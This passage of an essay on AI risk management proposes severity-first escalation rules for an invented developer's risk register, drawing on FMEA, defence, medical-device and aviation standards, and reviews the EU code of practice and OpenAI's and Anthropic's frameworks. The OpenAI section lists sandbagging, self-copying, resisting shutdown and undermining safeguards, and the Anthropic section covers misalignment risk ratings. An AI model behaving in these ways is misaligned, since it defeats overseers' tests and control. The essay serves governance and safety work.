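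A separate rating is also useful in practice because directors and regulators can't inspect an owner's beliefs. They can ask to see the records of 100 fires, but they can't tell from a bare "1%" whether any records exist. Ziosi and colleagues make a related point, warning that AI risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

### Why low confidence should not lower a score

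Multiplying a risk's score by a confidence factor, such as 1 for high and 0.5 for low, wrongly lowers the scores of risks with weak evidence. The payment shutdown would drop from 10 to 5 while the transformer stayed at 10, and an owner could lower a risk's score by never investigating it. Someone can also apply this discount without a formula, by calling a risk "speculative" and giving it a 1. A confidence factor does make sense in RICE, a formula product managers use to multiply the expected benefit of a new feature by their confidence in it, because a doubtful benefit is a weaker reason to spend money.

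Low confidence in a likelihood estimate should widen its range. As a starting point, the developer could multiply and divide each estimate by 2 for high confidence, 3 for medium and 10 for low, unless the risk owner has evidence for a different range. This fits the advice in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* to use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for new or rare AI risks. For extremely small estimates, a factor of 10 may be too little, and the owner should also work out the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

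The upper end of the range should then decide whether the entry goes to the board:

| Entry | Estimate | Confidence | Upper end | Score at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer fire | 1% | High | 1.2%, from records | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Payment shutdown | 1% | Low | 9.1%, from the workshop | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Biological attack | 0.5% | Low | 5%, from the factor of 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The payment shutdown and the biological attack now pass the threshold of 12, but the transformer fire does not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires a safety margin for uncertainty.

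The upper end of the likelihood range should decide only who looks at the entry. When directors decide how much to spend, they should consider the whole range and the average. If they used only the upper end, they would treat the payment shutdown as an expected loss of $182 million a year, about nine times the average estimate, and the developer might spend money on it that would prevent more harm elsewhere. An owner who wants to raise or lower the upper end should have to explain how the harm could be that likely or why it could not be.

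Sending the entry to the board doesn't improve the evidence, so a low confidence rating should also start a search for more. The owner would name the weakest answer on the form, the person who will work on it, the budget and a deadline. Some of this work is expensive, such as repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models. For the payment shutdown, a quick first step is to ask the employee who estimated 9.1% what the other nine might have missed.

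## Combining the dimensions and escalating on severity first

An entry in the imaginary developer's register can now have ratings for likelihood, impact, irreversibility and velocity, and a confidence rating for the evidence. The developer could include more of these in the formula by multiplying the first four.

The service outage gets a 1 for irreversibility, because engineers have rehearsed the repair. It gets a 5 for velocity, because customers lose the service within seconds and the repair takes hours. The biological attack gets a 5 for irreversibility. It gets a 3 for velocity if the attacker takes six months and the police would need about four months to find the attacker.

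| Entry (invented) | Likelihood | Impact | Irreversibility | Velocity | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 75 | 3.5 |
| Biological attack | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 | 3.5 |

The two entries tie whether the developer multiplies the ratings or averages them, so no threshold can send the attack to the board and leave out the outage. The tie still improves the attack's position from the original scores, which were 5 for the attack and 15 for the outage. Adding irreversibility put the attack ahead by 25 to 15, and adding velocity then brought the outage level. Even without velocity, defamation by a chatbot, with an irreversibility rating of 4, would score 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 and rank above the attack.

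### Why trade-offs hide extreme outcomes

These formulas are compensatory, meaning a low rating on one factor can offset a high rating on another. School grades often work this way, since a good mark in history can make up for a bad one in chemistry. In a driving test, by contrast, anyone who drives through a red light fails, however well they park.

Heavier weights don't solve the problem until they are extreme. Suppose the developer adds likelihood and impact but multiplies the impact rating by a weight, w. The hardest case is a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, against a lesser risk with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 5. The catastrophe ranks higher only if:

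5w + 1 > 4w + 5

So w has to be more than 4. If irreversibility and velocity are also in the sum, the catastrophe could have a 1 on all three other factors and the lesser risk a 5 on each. The condition becomes 5w + 3 > 4w + 15, and w has to be more than 12. With a weight that large, the other ratings only affect the order of entries with the same impact rating, so it would be simpler to replace the formula with a severity-first rule.

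Taking the highest of the four ratings avoids compensation, but it would give both the outage and the attack a 5, the outage because it is frequent and the attack because it is deadly.

Expected loss is also compensatory, because halving the probability makes up for doubling the loss. This is reasonable if both estimates are good. On the logarithmic scales described earlier, the attack scores 10 and the outage 8, but that ranking depends on the owner's estimate that the attack has a 0.5% chance a year. If the owner had estimated one in 200,000, the attack would score 7 and rank below the outage.

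For entries with low confidence, the developer uses the upper end of the likelihood range. This helps, but the score still depends on the same estimate. If the owner puts the attack at 0.5%, the upper end is 5% and the entry scores 15. If the owner writes 0.4% instead, which nobody has good enough evidence to tell from 0.5%, the upper end is 4%, the entry scores 10 and the board never sees it.

### How carmakers replaced the Risk Priority Number

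Engineers met the same problem in failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that carmakers and their suppliers use to find faults before production. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A 10 for detection means checks would probably miss the fault. Multiplying the three ratings gives the Risk Priority Number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

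Quality Digest (2020) compares two faults that both score 240. The first is rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the second is rated 3, 8 and 10. Inspectors catch nearly every case of the first fault, but the few they miss can kill someone. The second fault reaches many customers but only annoys them.

In 2019 two trade associations, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with "Action Priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists this replacement among the handbook's main changes. The team looks up its severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table to find a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection.

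*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) sets out the table and what each result requires. For a high priority, the team must either make an improvement or write down a strong justification for not making one. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do nothing. A fault rated 9, 6 and 1 gets a high priority even though its Risk Priority Number is only 54, while a fault rated 3, 7 and 10 gets a low priority with a Risk Priority Number of 210.

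To compare the methods, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings and used a Risk Priority Number of 100 as the cut-off for action. Of the 3,199 combinations with a high Action Priority, 249 fell below the cut-off. Another 625 combinations had a low Action Priority but were above it. The old method can therefore miss combinations that need action and flag ones that don't, though these figures don't measure how often that would happen in a factory, because real faults are not random.

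The new table still gives a fault low priority if its occurrence rating is 1, even when its severity is 10 and nobody would detect it. That is sensible if the team has made the cause impossible, which Barsalou notes a very low occurrence rating can mean, but dangerous if the team chose the rating on a hunch. Quality Digest reports a stricter older practice, in which any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention regardless of its Risk Priority Number.

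### Four kinds of severity-first rule

A severity-first rule escalates an entry because of how bad the outcome would be, whatever its estimated likelihood. Organisations can write such a rule in at least four ways:

- **Minimum rank.** An entry in the top impact band can never fall below a set rank, however unlikely it is.
- **Severity plus irreversibility.** An entry goes up if the harm would be both extreme and hard to undo.
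- **No likelihood without evidence.** Where nobody can estimate the likelihood, the organisation ignores it and goes by severity.
- **Proof of low likelihood.** An extreme entry goes up unless its owner can show that it is very unlikely.

They would treat the developer's entries differently. The table includes the fire in a power transformer and the shutdown of a bank's payment system by AI agents, the two $2 billion entries used earlier to explain confidence. The assumptions are that the minimum rank is high enough to reach the board and that insurance would pay for a full recovery from either loss within a year.

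| Rule | Theft of weights | Biological attack | Payment shutdown | Transformer fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity plus irreversibility | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No likelihood without evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof of low likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The transformer fire is escalated under the last rule because good records show that its chance is 1% a year, which is not very low for a $2 billion loss.

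All four kinds have precedents in other fields.

### Minimum ranks in military standards

In the British defence standard that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, a catastrophic accident never falls below class C, however unlikely it is, while critical, marginal and negligible accidents can fall to D, the lowest class, if they are unlikely enough.

The American equivalent is MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its matrix has four risk levels: high, serious, medium and low. A catastrophic hazard is rated high if it is frequent, probable or occasional, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable. It can therefore never be rated low, and it is removed from the matrix only if it is eliminated.

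A minimum rank is easy to add to an existing matrix, but it may not raise a catastrophic hazard's rank by much. In the American matrix, an improbable marginal hazard is rated medium, the same as the minimum for a catastrophic one. A reader who saw only the risk level could not tell an accident that might kill a whole crew from one that might cause a minor injury. A minimum rank works as an escalation rule only if it is high enough to send the risk to someone with the authority to stop the activity.

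### Severity and irremediability in human rights guidance

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out how companies should deal with harm they might do to people. Companies judge severity by scale, scope and reversibility (which the Principles call "irremediable character"), the same three characteristics as in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable.

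The UN's interpretive guide explains that likelihood can help a company decide what to do first, but that severity is the predominant factor. A harm can count as severe because of its gravity, scope or permanence alone. The test is therefore non-compensatory, meaning that a small scope doesn't offset a grave or permanent harm.

The Principles are less useful for setting an escalation threshold because they treat severity as relative to the company's other human rights impacts. A company can use them to decide which harm to address first, but not which harms it must report to its directors.

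### Software whose failure rate nobody can estimate

Several safety standards don't require a likelihood estimate for software failures, because past failures are a poor guide to future ones. Unlike mechanical parts, which wear out at measurable rates, software fails when it meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of harm to list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. IEC 62304, a companion standard for medical software, requires the manufacturer to assume a probability of 1 that the software will fail. Software is class A if a failure could not lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if it could lead to a non-serious injury, and class C if it could lead to death or serious injury. The class determines how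 thoroughly the manufacturer must design, test and document the software.

The manufacturer may still count safeguards outside the software, such as a valve that limits the dose a pump can deliver. For the biological attack, the developer would assume that the model gives the dangerous answer, then ask what else could stop the user from carrying out an attack. It might count laboratories that check who is ordering genetic material, but it could not count the model's own training to refuse.

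American defence engineers do something similar. When they calculate how a system could fail, they typically set the probability of a software failure to 1, according to slides from NDIA, an association of US defence companies. MIL-STD-882E also has a separate table for software, which replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has over the hazard. Level 1 in this table requires the most thorough work: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing.

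| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant (other safeguards also work) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential (a person decides) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a team leaves level 1 work unfinished, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Severity determines how much work is required, and missing evidence raises the risk level.

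The table suits AI agents well, because a developer usually knows how much an agent can do without a person's approval even when it doesn't know how often the agent will fail. An agent that can shut down a bank's payment system by itself would be at level 1. If it could only recommend a shutdown to an engineer, it would be at level 3, provided the engineer actually checks the recommendations.

### Proof of low likelihood in aviation

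The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, considers likelihood in its rule but puts severity first. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure".

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines a catastrophic condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A condition is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At one in a billion, the condition would occur an average of 0.05 times if 1,000 aircraft each flew 50,000 hours.

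The ban on single failures doesn't depend on that number. The manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail on any flight "regardless of its probability", and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. If the imaginary developer's three controls against theft shared a password, they would count as a single control under this rule.

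The FAA, not the engineer responsible for the part, decides the exceptions. The rule exempts a few failures that other regulations cover, such as an engine rotor that breaks up and throws debris through its casing. The guidance also allows a single failure to count as extremely improbable if it could cause a catastrophe only in extremely remote conditions, or if it is so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. A calculation alone is generally not enough, because its assumptions and data are uncertain.

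In aviation, the severity of a failure determines how low its likelihood must be and how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. A risk register usually works in the opposite order. The owner estimates a likelihood, and the resulting score determines how closely anyone examines the risk.

An AI developer could copy this order but not the one-in-a-billion figure. Aircraft engineers can combine measured failure rates for separate parts, but the developer has no measured rate of attempted misuse. It could more easily adopt the ban on single failures, by requiring that no single stolen password, dishonest employee or failed filter be enough to cause a catastrophe.

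### Suggestions for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett propose three changes to the risk matrix for companies trying to build very capable AI. The first adds a top consequence band called "global". They start from an existing AI matrix in which "catastrophic" includes a death or a permanent total disability, so a single fatal accident would fall in the same band as a pandemic.

They also suggest giving consequence more weight than likelihood. In their example, a global risk with the third-highest likelihood is in the top priority class, while a major risk (the third-highest consequence) with the highest likelihood is only in the second. This is the right direction, but the example wouldn't raise the priority of the biological attack. On the imaginary developer's scales, the third-highest likelihood is a rating of 3, and an entry with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 5 already scores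 15 and goes to the board. To escalate the attack, the company would have to extend the top priority class down to the lowest likelihood.

Their most radical proposal is to replace likelihood with vulnerability when likelihood is too uncertain. The company would rate its vulnerability high, medium or low, mainly by whether it has effective controls. It could also consider where the threat comes from, whether the harm would be intentional and how fast it would develop. For theft of the weights, the risk owner would estimate how far a capable thief would get instead of how often thieves will try. The company can test this by hiring people to try to break in.

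But including vulnerability can again let a low rating on one criterion offset a high rating on another. Koessler and Schuett would let a company weight these criteria and combine them into one score, so a slow risk with weak controls could be rated "medium". If a "low" rating then kept a global risk from reaching the board, the company's confidence in its own controls would have the same effect that a low likelihood had before.

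### A complete rule

The rule proposed below for the imaginary developer keeps the ordinary threshold of 12 and adds a severity list. The rule combines severity with irreversibility, and an entry can leave the list for low likelihood only if there is proof.

1. **Trigger.** An entry goes on the severity list if its plausible worst outcome has an impact rating of 5 and an irreversibility rating of 4 or 5. Someone outside the owner's team checks both ratings. The estimated likelihood plays no part.
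2. **Plausibility test.** The owner writes down each step from the company's activity to the harm. The entry fails only if two specialists from outside the team agree that a particular step contradicts well-established knowledge, or needs something that nobody has or is likely to build before the next review. "Very unlikely" is not a reason. The specialists sign their reasons and look again before each new model comes out.
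3. **Decision-maker.** The board decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it or stop the activity. It records its reasons. An executive can't decide on its behalf.
4. **Deadline.** The board decides within 30 days, and before the company takes any related step that it can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. If it misses the deadline, the activity stops until it decides.
5. **Leaving the list.** An entry leaves if the company has ended the activity, if a tested change has brought the impact or irreversibility rating below the trigger, or if the owner has shown with high confidence that the chance is below one in a million a year. The board approves each removal. A new model or a relevant incident puts the entry back on the list until someone has checked that the reason still holds.

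The limit of one in a million comes from the ordinary threshold, under which risks scoring 12 or more go to the board. The smallest expected loss that can score 12 is about $2 million a year, from a 20% annual chance of losing $10 million. A one-in-a-million annual chance of a $1 trillion attack has an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is less than that minimum.

Few owners could meet this limit. A clean record would have to cover about 3 million company-years, so the owner would instead need a well-tested argument for why the harm can't happen. Most entries would leave because the company had stopped the activity or found a way to limit the damage.

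### The register under the rule

The copyright judgment gets an irreversibility rating of 2 here, because the developer has set money aside for it.

| Entry (invented) | Score | Irreversibility | Why it goes to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 15 | 1 | Ordinary score |
| Leak of user data | 12 | 5 | Ordinary score |
| Copyright judgment | 12 | 2 | Ordinary score |
| Theft of model weights | 10 | 5 | Severity list |
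| Payment shutdown | 10 | 2 | Score of 15 at the upper end of its likelihood range |
| Transformer fire | 10 | 2 | It doesn't |
| Defamation by a chatbot | 8 | 4 | It doesn't |
| Biological attack | 5 | 5 | Severity list |

The theft and the attack now go to the board even if the risk owners halve the likelihoods. Defamation stays off the list because its impact rating is only 2, although some of the damage is hard to undo. The transformer fire stays off because the damage could be reversed with insurance and a new transformer.

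An entry in which a chatbot discovers a sentence that kills anyone who reads it would fail the plausibility test, because no known brain mechanism would let reading a sentence cause death. The biological attack passes because people have obtained dangerous organisms before and disease can kill thousands. The open question is how much a model would help.

The rule can leave out a risk with very large losses if the damage can be repaired. In the earlier example of a cyberattack that could spread and cost $20 billion, the annual chance of the worst case was 0.8%. If companies could rebuild their systems within ten years, the irreversibility rating would be 3 and the entry would not make the severity list. With medium confidence, the upper end of its likelihood range would be 2.4% and the entry would score 10, so the board would not see a risk with an expected loss of about $160 million a year.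 The developer could close this gap by dropping the irreversibility condition for losses above $10 billion, though this would make the list longer.

### Testing the argument

The case for such a rule rests on four premises:

1. Directors should decide whether the company runs a risk of irreversible catastrophe.
2. Estimates of likelihood for these risks are too unreliable to determine whether directors see them.
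3. People can judge severity well enough to use it instead.
4. Directors can deal with the resulting list without neglecting other risks.

Directors can stop the activity, which the owner of an entry usually can't, and recording their decision gives a court or a regulator someone to question. These are reasons to accept the first premise, even though directors have no special knowledge of biology or computer security and owe their duties mainly to shareholders. The rule doesn't ensure that directors will decide well, and it is no substitute for regulators who represent the public.

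One objection to the second premise is that even a bad estimate helps separate real dangers from fantasies, and that ignoring likelihood would expose the board to "Pascal's mugging". This is a good argument for a plausibility test, which the FAA has for the same reason. People can often describe how a harm would happen even when they can't say how likely it is.

A scenario can still pass if it depends on ten steps that are each possible but unlikely. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the overall chance would be one in 10 billion. The scenario would go on the list at first, but the owner could get it removed by producing evidence that the steps are unlikely. Good evidence for only six or seven of them might be enough to bring the estimate to one in a million or lower. Listing such a scenario wastes some work, but dismissing a real danger as fantasy could do far more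 harm.

**Under-rated severity.** Once a low likelihood rating can no longer keep an entry from the board, an owner who wants to avoid attention may lower the impact rating instead. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know how a matrix works may, even unconsciously, choose likelihoods or severities that attract less scrutiny. The owner of the attack entry could say that a typical attack would kill 40 people, which is below the developer's threshold of 50 deaths for the top band.

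This is a serious weakness, but a low severity score is harder to defend than a low likelihood score. One past event can show that an outcome is possible, but it takes many to show how often it happens. Epidemics have killed millions of people, so an owner who estimates that a biological attack would kill at most 40 has to explain what would stop the disease from spreading. Under the rule, owners also give the worst plausible outcome rather than the typical one, and an outsider checks it.

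Owners can also split an entry. Koessler and Schuett point out that describing risks in more detail produces more entries with lower ratings. Splitting the biological attack by which safeguard the user gets around would make each part less likely, but each could still kill thousands and so would trigger the rule. Splitting by victim is more effective because it can lower the impact rating. A cyberattack that cost five hospital groups $400 million each would be rated 5 for impact as one entry but 4 as five separate entries. The outsider who checks the ratings should therefore add up the harm from all entries with the same cause.

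The Ministry of Defence uses its matrix partly to avoid swamping senior managers, and a severity list could undo that. Suppose 12 entries go to the board under the ordinary threshold, and the directors spend three hours a year on them, or 15 minutes each. If the severity list adds 25 more entries to the same three hours, each gets less than five minutes.

The developer can group entries that would need the same decision, so ten ways of stealing the weights might need only one discussion of security. After its first decision on an entry, the board could hear about it again only when something changed, with a short review once a year. If the list is still too long, the top impact band probably starts too low, and the developer could use something like Koessler and Schuett's "global" band as the trigger. But if the developer's business does create 25 separate risks of irreversible catastrophe,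 it should give its directors more than three hours to consider them.

Reviewing these risks together also shows directors the combined likelihood, which they would miss if they saw the entries one at a time. If six independent catastrophes each have a 0.9% chance a year, each scores 5. The chance that at least one happens in a year is 1 − 0.991^6, or about 5.3%, which would get a likelihood rating of 3 and a score of 15.

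Directors who spend their time on catastrophes may neglect harms that happen every day. Suppose fraudsters use the developer's model to steal $300 from each of a million people a year. If the register's entry describes a single fraud, its impact rating is 1 and it scores 5 × 1 = 5. The total loss is $300 million a year, far more than an outage costs.

Removing the severity list would not help this entry, because the fault is in how the owner defined it. If the owner rates the total harm over a year, the entry scores 5 × 4 = 20 and goes to the board through the ordinary threshold. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) notes that some harms to individuals become catastrophic by accumulating. The objection is stronger when it is about the board's time, since an hour spent on biological attacks can't be spent on fraud. The board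 could reserve part of each meeting for entries that arrive through the ordinary threshold.

The fourth premise is therefore the least secure. It depends on how many entries qualify and how well the developer groups them, and no AI developer has published a register that would show either. Before adopting the rule, the developer could try it on its existing register and count the entries that would move.

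### Escalating an entry is not the same as spending on it

A severity-first rule determines who reviews a risk. How much the company should spend on that risk is a separate decision that depends heavily on likelihood.

Suppose the board is considering a new monitoring system that costs $20 million a year and would cut the chance of the biological attack by a fifth. With $1 trillion of harm at stake, the system is worth its cost if the annual chance of an attack is above one in 10,000:

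0.0001 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $20 million

If the owner's estimate of 0.5% is right, the system would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm a year, and the board should buy it (if it counts harm to the public as well as to the company). If the likelihood is one in a million, the system would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere. To decide, the directors only need to know whether the likelihood is above or below one in 10,000. If nobody can tell them, they might first pay for research to find out.

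Conversely, the transformer fire never reaches the board but has an expected loss of $20 million a year. If a $5 million sprinkler system would halve the risk, the data centre's manager should buy it without waiting for the board.

Confusing the two questions can weaken a severity-first rule. If every entry on the list automatically required expensive controls, owners would have a strong reason to keep their risks off it. Under Action Priority, a team can avoid this problem by responding to a high priority with a written justification instead of an improvement. The imaginary developer's board can likewise accept a risk without spending anything, as long as it records why.

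## What AI rules and AI developers record today

AI laws and company policies already mention irreversibility, speed and uncertainty, but seldom require anyone to rate them. Companies typically use these factors either to choose which risks to assess or, after the assessment, to decide how cautious to be. During the assessment, they estimate only probability and severity, or describe what their models can do.

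### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. Before a company that has signed the code releases a model, it works through four steps:

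1. It identifies the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities.
2. It analyses each one.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

In the first step, when a company looks for systemic risks, it should consider the characteristics listed in Appendix 1.2.2. These include high velocity, where harm could outpace the response, and harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Every company's list includes four risks regardless of these characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The characteristics therefore matter most for other risks.

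In the second step, Measure 3.4 requires only an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The company can give it as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so a five-by-five grid would be acceptable despite its faults. The drafters had little room to ask for a different kind of estimate, because the AI Act itself defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

As a result, irreversibility can put a risk on the list without affecting its score. Suppose the imaginary developer identifies two risks beyond the usual four. AI agents could shut down a bank's payment system in seconds, and a government could slowly become unable to pay benefits without AI agents. The first is listed because it is fast, and the second because it is hard to reverse. If the developer rates both "unlikely" and "severe", they go in the same cell of the matrix, and readers can't tell from it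 which one is hard to reverse.

The code allows companies to count irreversibility as part of severity, as the Council of Europe's method does, but doesn't require it. Two companies could therefore give the same irreversible harm different scores and both comply.

The code accounts for confidence in the third step, where Measure 4.1 requires the developer to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. This is close to using the upper end of a likelihood range, but the code doesn't set the size of the margin. Suppose the developer accepts a risk only if its annual chance is below one in 10,000, and it estimates the chance at one in 30,000. Doubling the estimate as a margin gives one in 15,000, which is still acceptable, but multiplying it by ten gives one in 3,000, so the developer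 has to add safeguards.

Two of the code's general principles can conflict. Under the precautionary principle, companies should take particular care where there is too little scientific knowledge for a complete assessment. The code draws only one consequence from this, that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. Under the principle of proportionality, the degree of scrutiny should match the size of the risk. But a company learns the size of a risk by scrutinising it, so an early estimate that is too low gives the company a reason not to look harder. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by using severity alone to decide how much evidence a manufacturer needs.

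### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI follows some dangerous capabilities more closely than others. It calls these Tracked Categories, and a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

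- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe.** The harm reaches the level above.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

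None of the five criteria concerns how likely the harm is. To that extent this is a severity-first rule, with a plausibility test much like the one proposed for the imaginary developer. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

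The last criterion combines velocity and irreversibility, but a harm has to meet only one of them, so the criterion excludes only harms that are both delayed and repairable. This exclusion is a problem when people don't repair what they could. In the benefit payments example, an assessor in year two would call the harm remediable because officials could still retrain staff and rebuild the software, but by year ten it would no longer be remediable. The criterion also ignores response time, since it measures how soon people feel the harm after the outcome has occurred, not how long anyone had to prevent it.

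Requiring all five criteria means that a risk can be plausible, severe and irreversible and still miss the list because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts such capabilities in a second group, Research Categories. There are five:

- carrying out long plans without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than in real use;
- copying itself and resisting shutdown;
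- undermining safeguards;
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI says it includes some of these risks because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. It includes others because they could weaken the safeguards against other risks, even though they do no direct harm.

If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. For a Research Category, it commits to studying the threat, improving the tests and publishing summaries where feasible. Weaker evidence therefore leads to weaker obligations, as it would if a risk score were multiplied by a confidence factor.

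OpenAI could rightly reply that a capability threshold is useless without a test to show when a model has crossed it. But the standards for medical and military software deal with the same difficulty by assuming that the software will fail and basing the amount of work required on how severe the failure would be. OpenAI does something similar for sandbagging. If it can't get a model to show its full ability, one of its options is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. It could extend that approach to the other Research Categories.

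### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI still uses its earlier *Preparedness Framework* for the most serious risks. The newer framework has a much lower threshold, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage would far exceed that threshold but would still be well short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework.

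OpenAI estimates severity and probability for three of its four risk categories: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its risk analysis has no separate rating for irreversibility or speed.

OpenAI expresses its estimates as tiers of capability where it can. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 2 model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one. A tier describes what someone could do with the model, but it isn't a likelihood, because it leaves open how many people would try and how many would succeed. Tiers have an advantage over a register's likelihood column because a company can test what a model can do but has no record of attacks to estimate a frequency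 from.

The framework deals with uncertainty better than the five criteria do. OpenAI treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence, so missing evidence led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it did this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than promising to do it every time. Such a promise would be valuable because a developer can have commercial reasons not to declare a threshold crossed.

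OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would make that reasoning outdated. Listing these changes serves the same purpose as putting an expiry date on a confidence rating.

### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic comes closest to publishing register entries. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. It has to analyse the residual risk from each main threat and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then send it to the board. The board has to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. A worse rating doesn't by itself require the board's approval.

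Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned, roughly, if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider its reasoning or actions unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic rates known and new weapons separately, which makes four ratings. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), none of the ratings that changed rose above "low", although Anthropic was less sure than before of its "low" for automated research.

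The ratings are words that don't seem to stand for numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* called the risk from one model "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the risk from a stronger model very low but higher than for previous models. In August, the rating for misalignment became "low". The words show the direction of change but not its size. If one director takes "low" to mean one in 100 and another takes it to mean one in 100,000, their expected losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe are $10 billion and $10 million respectively. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". By contrast, the seven bands that US intelligence analysts use have percentages attached.

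Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because it had become less sure of its arguments, though it thought they probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It is right to raise a rating when the evidence gets weaker. But when one word covers both risk and confidence, readers can't distinguish a well-understood low risk from a very low one that Anthropic isn't sure about. More research might quickly lower the rating in the second case, while only better safeguards would reduce the risk in the first.

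Mowshowitz thinks the total risk is at least "low" and leans towards "medium". He notes that the report rates one component, the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low". The total can't be lower than one of its components, so it can't be "very low".

The report gets to its rating by splitting the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it considers how probable the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and what share of the harm would get past the safeguards. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the levels:

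| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, for probability and harm together | | Low |

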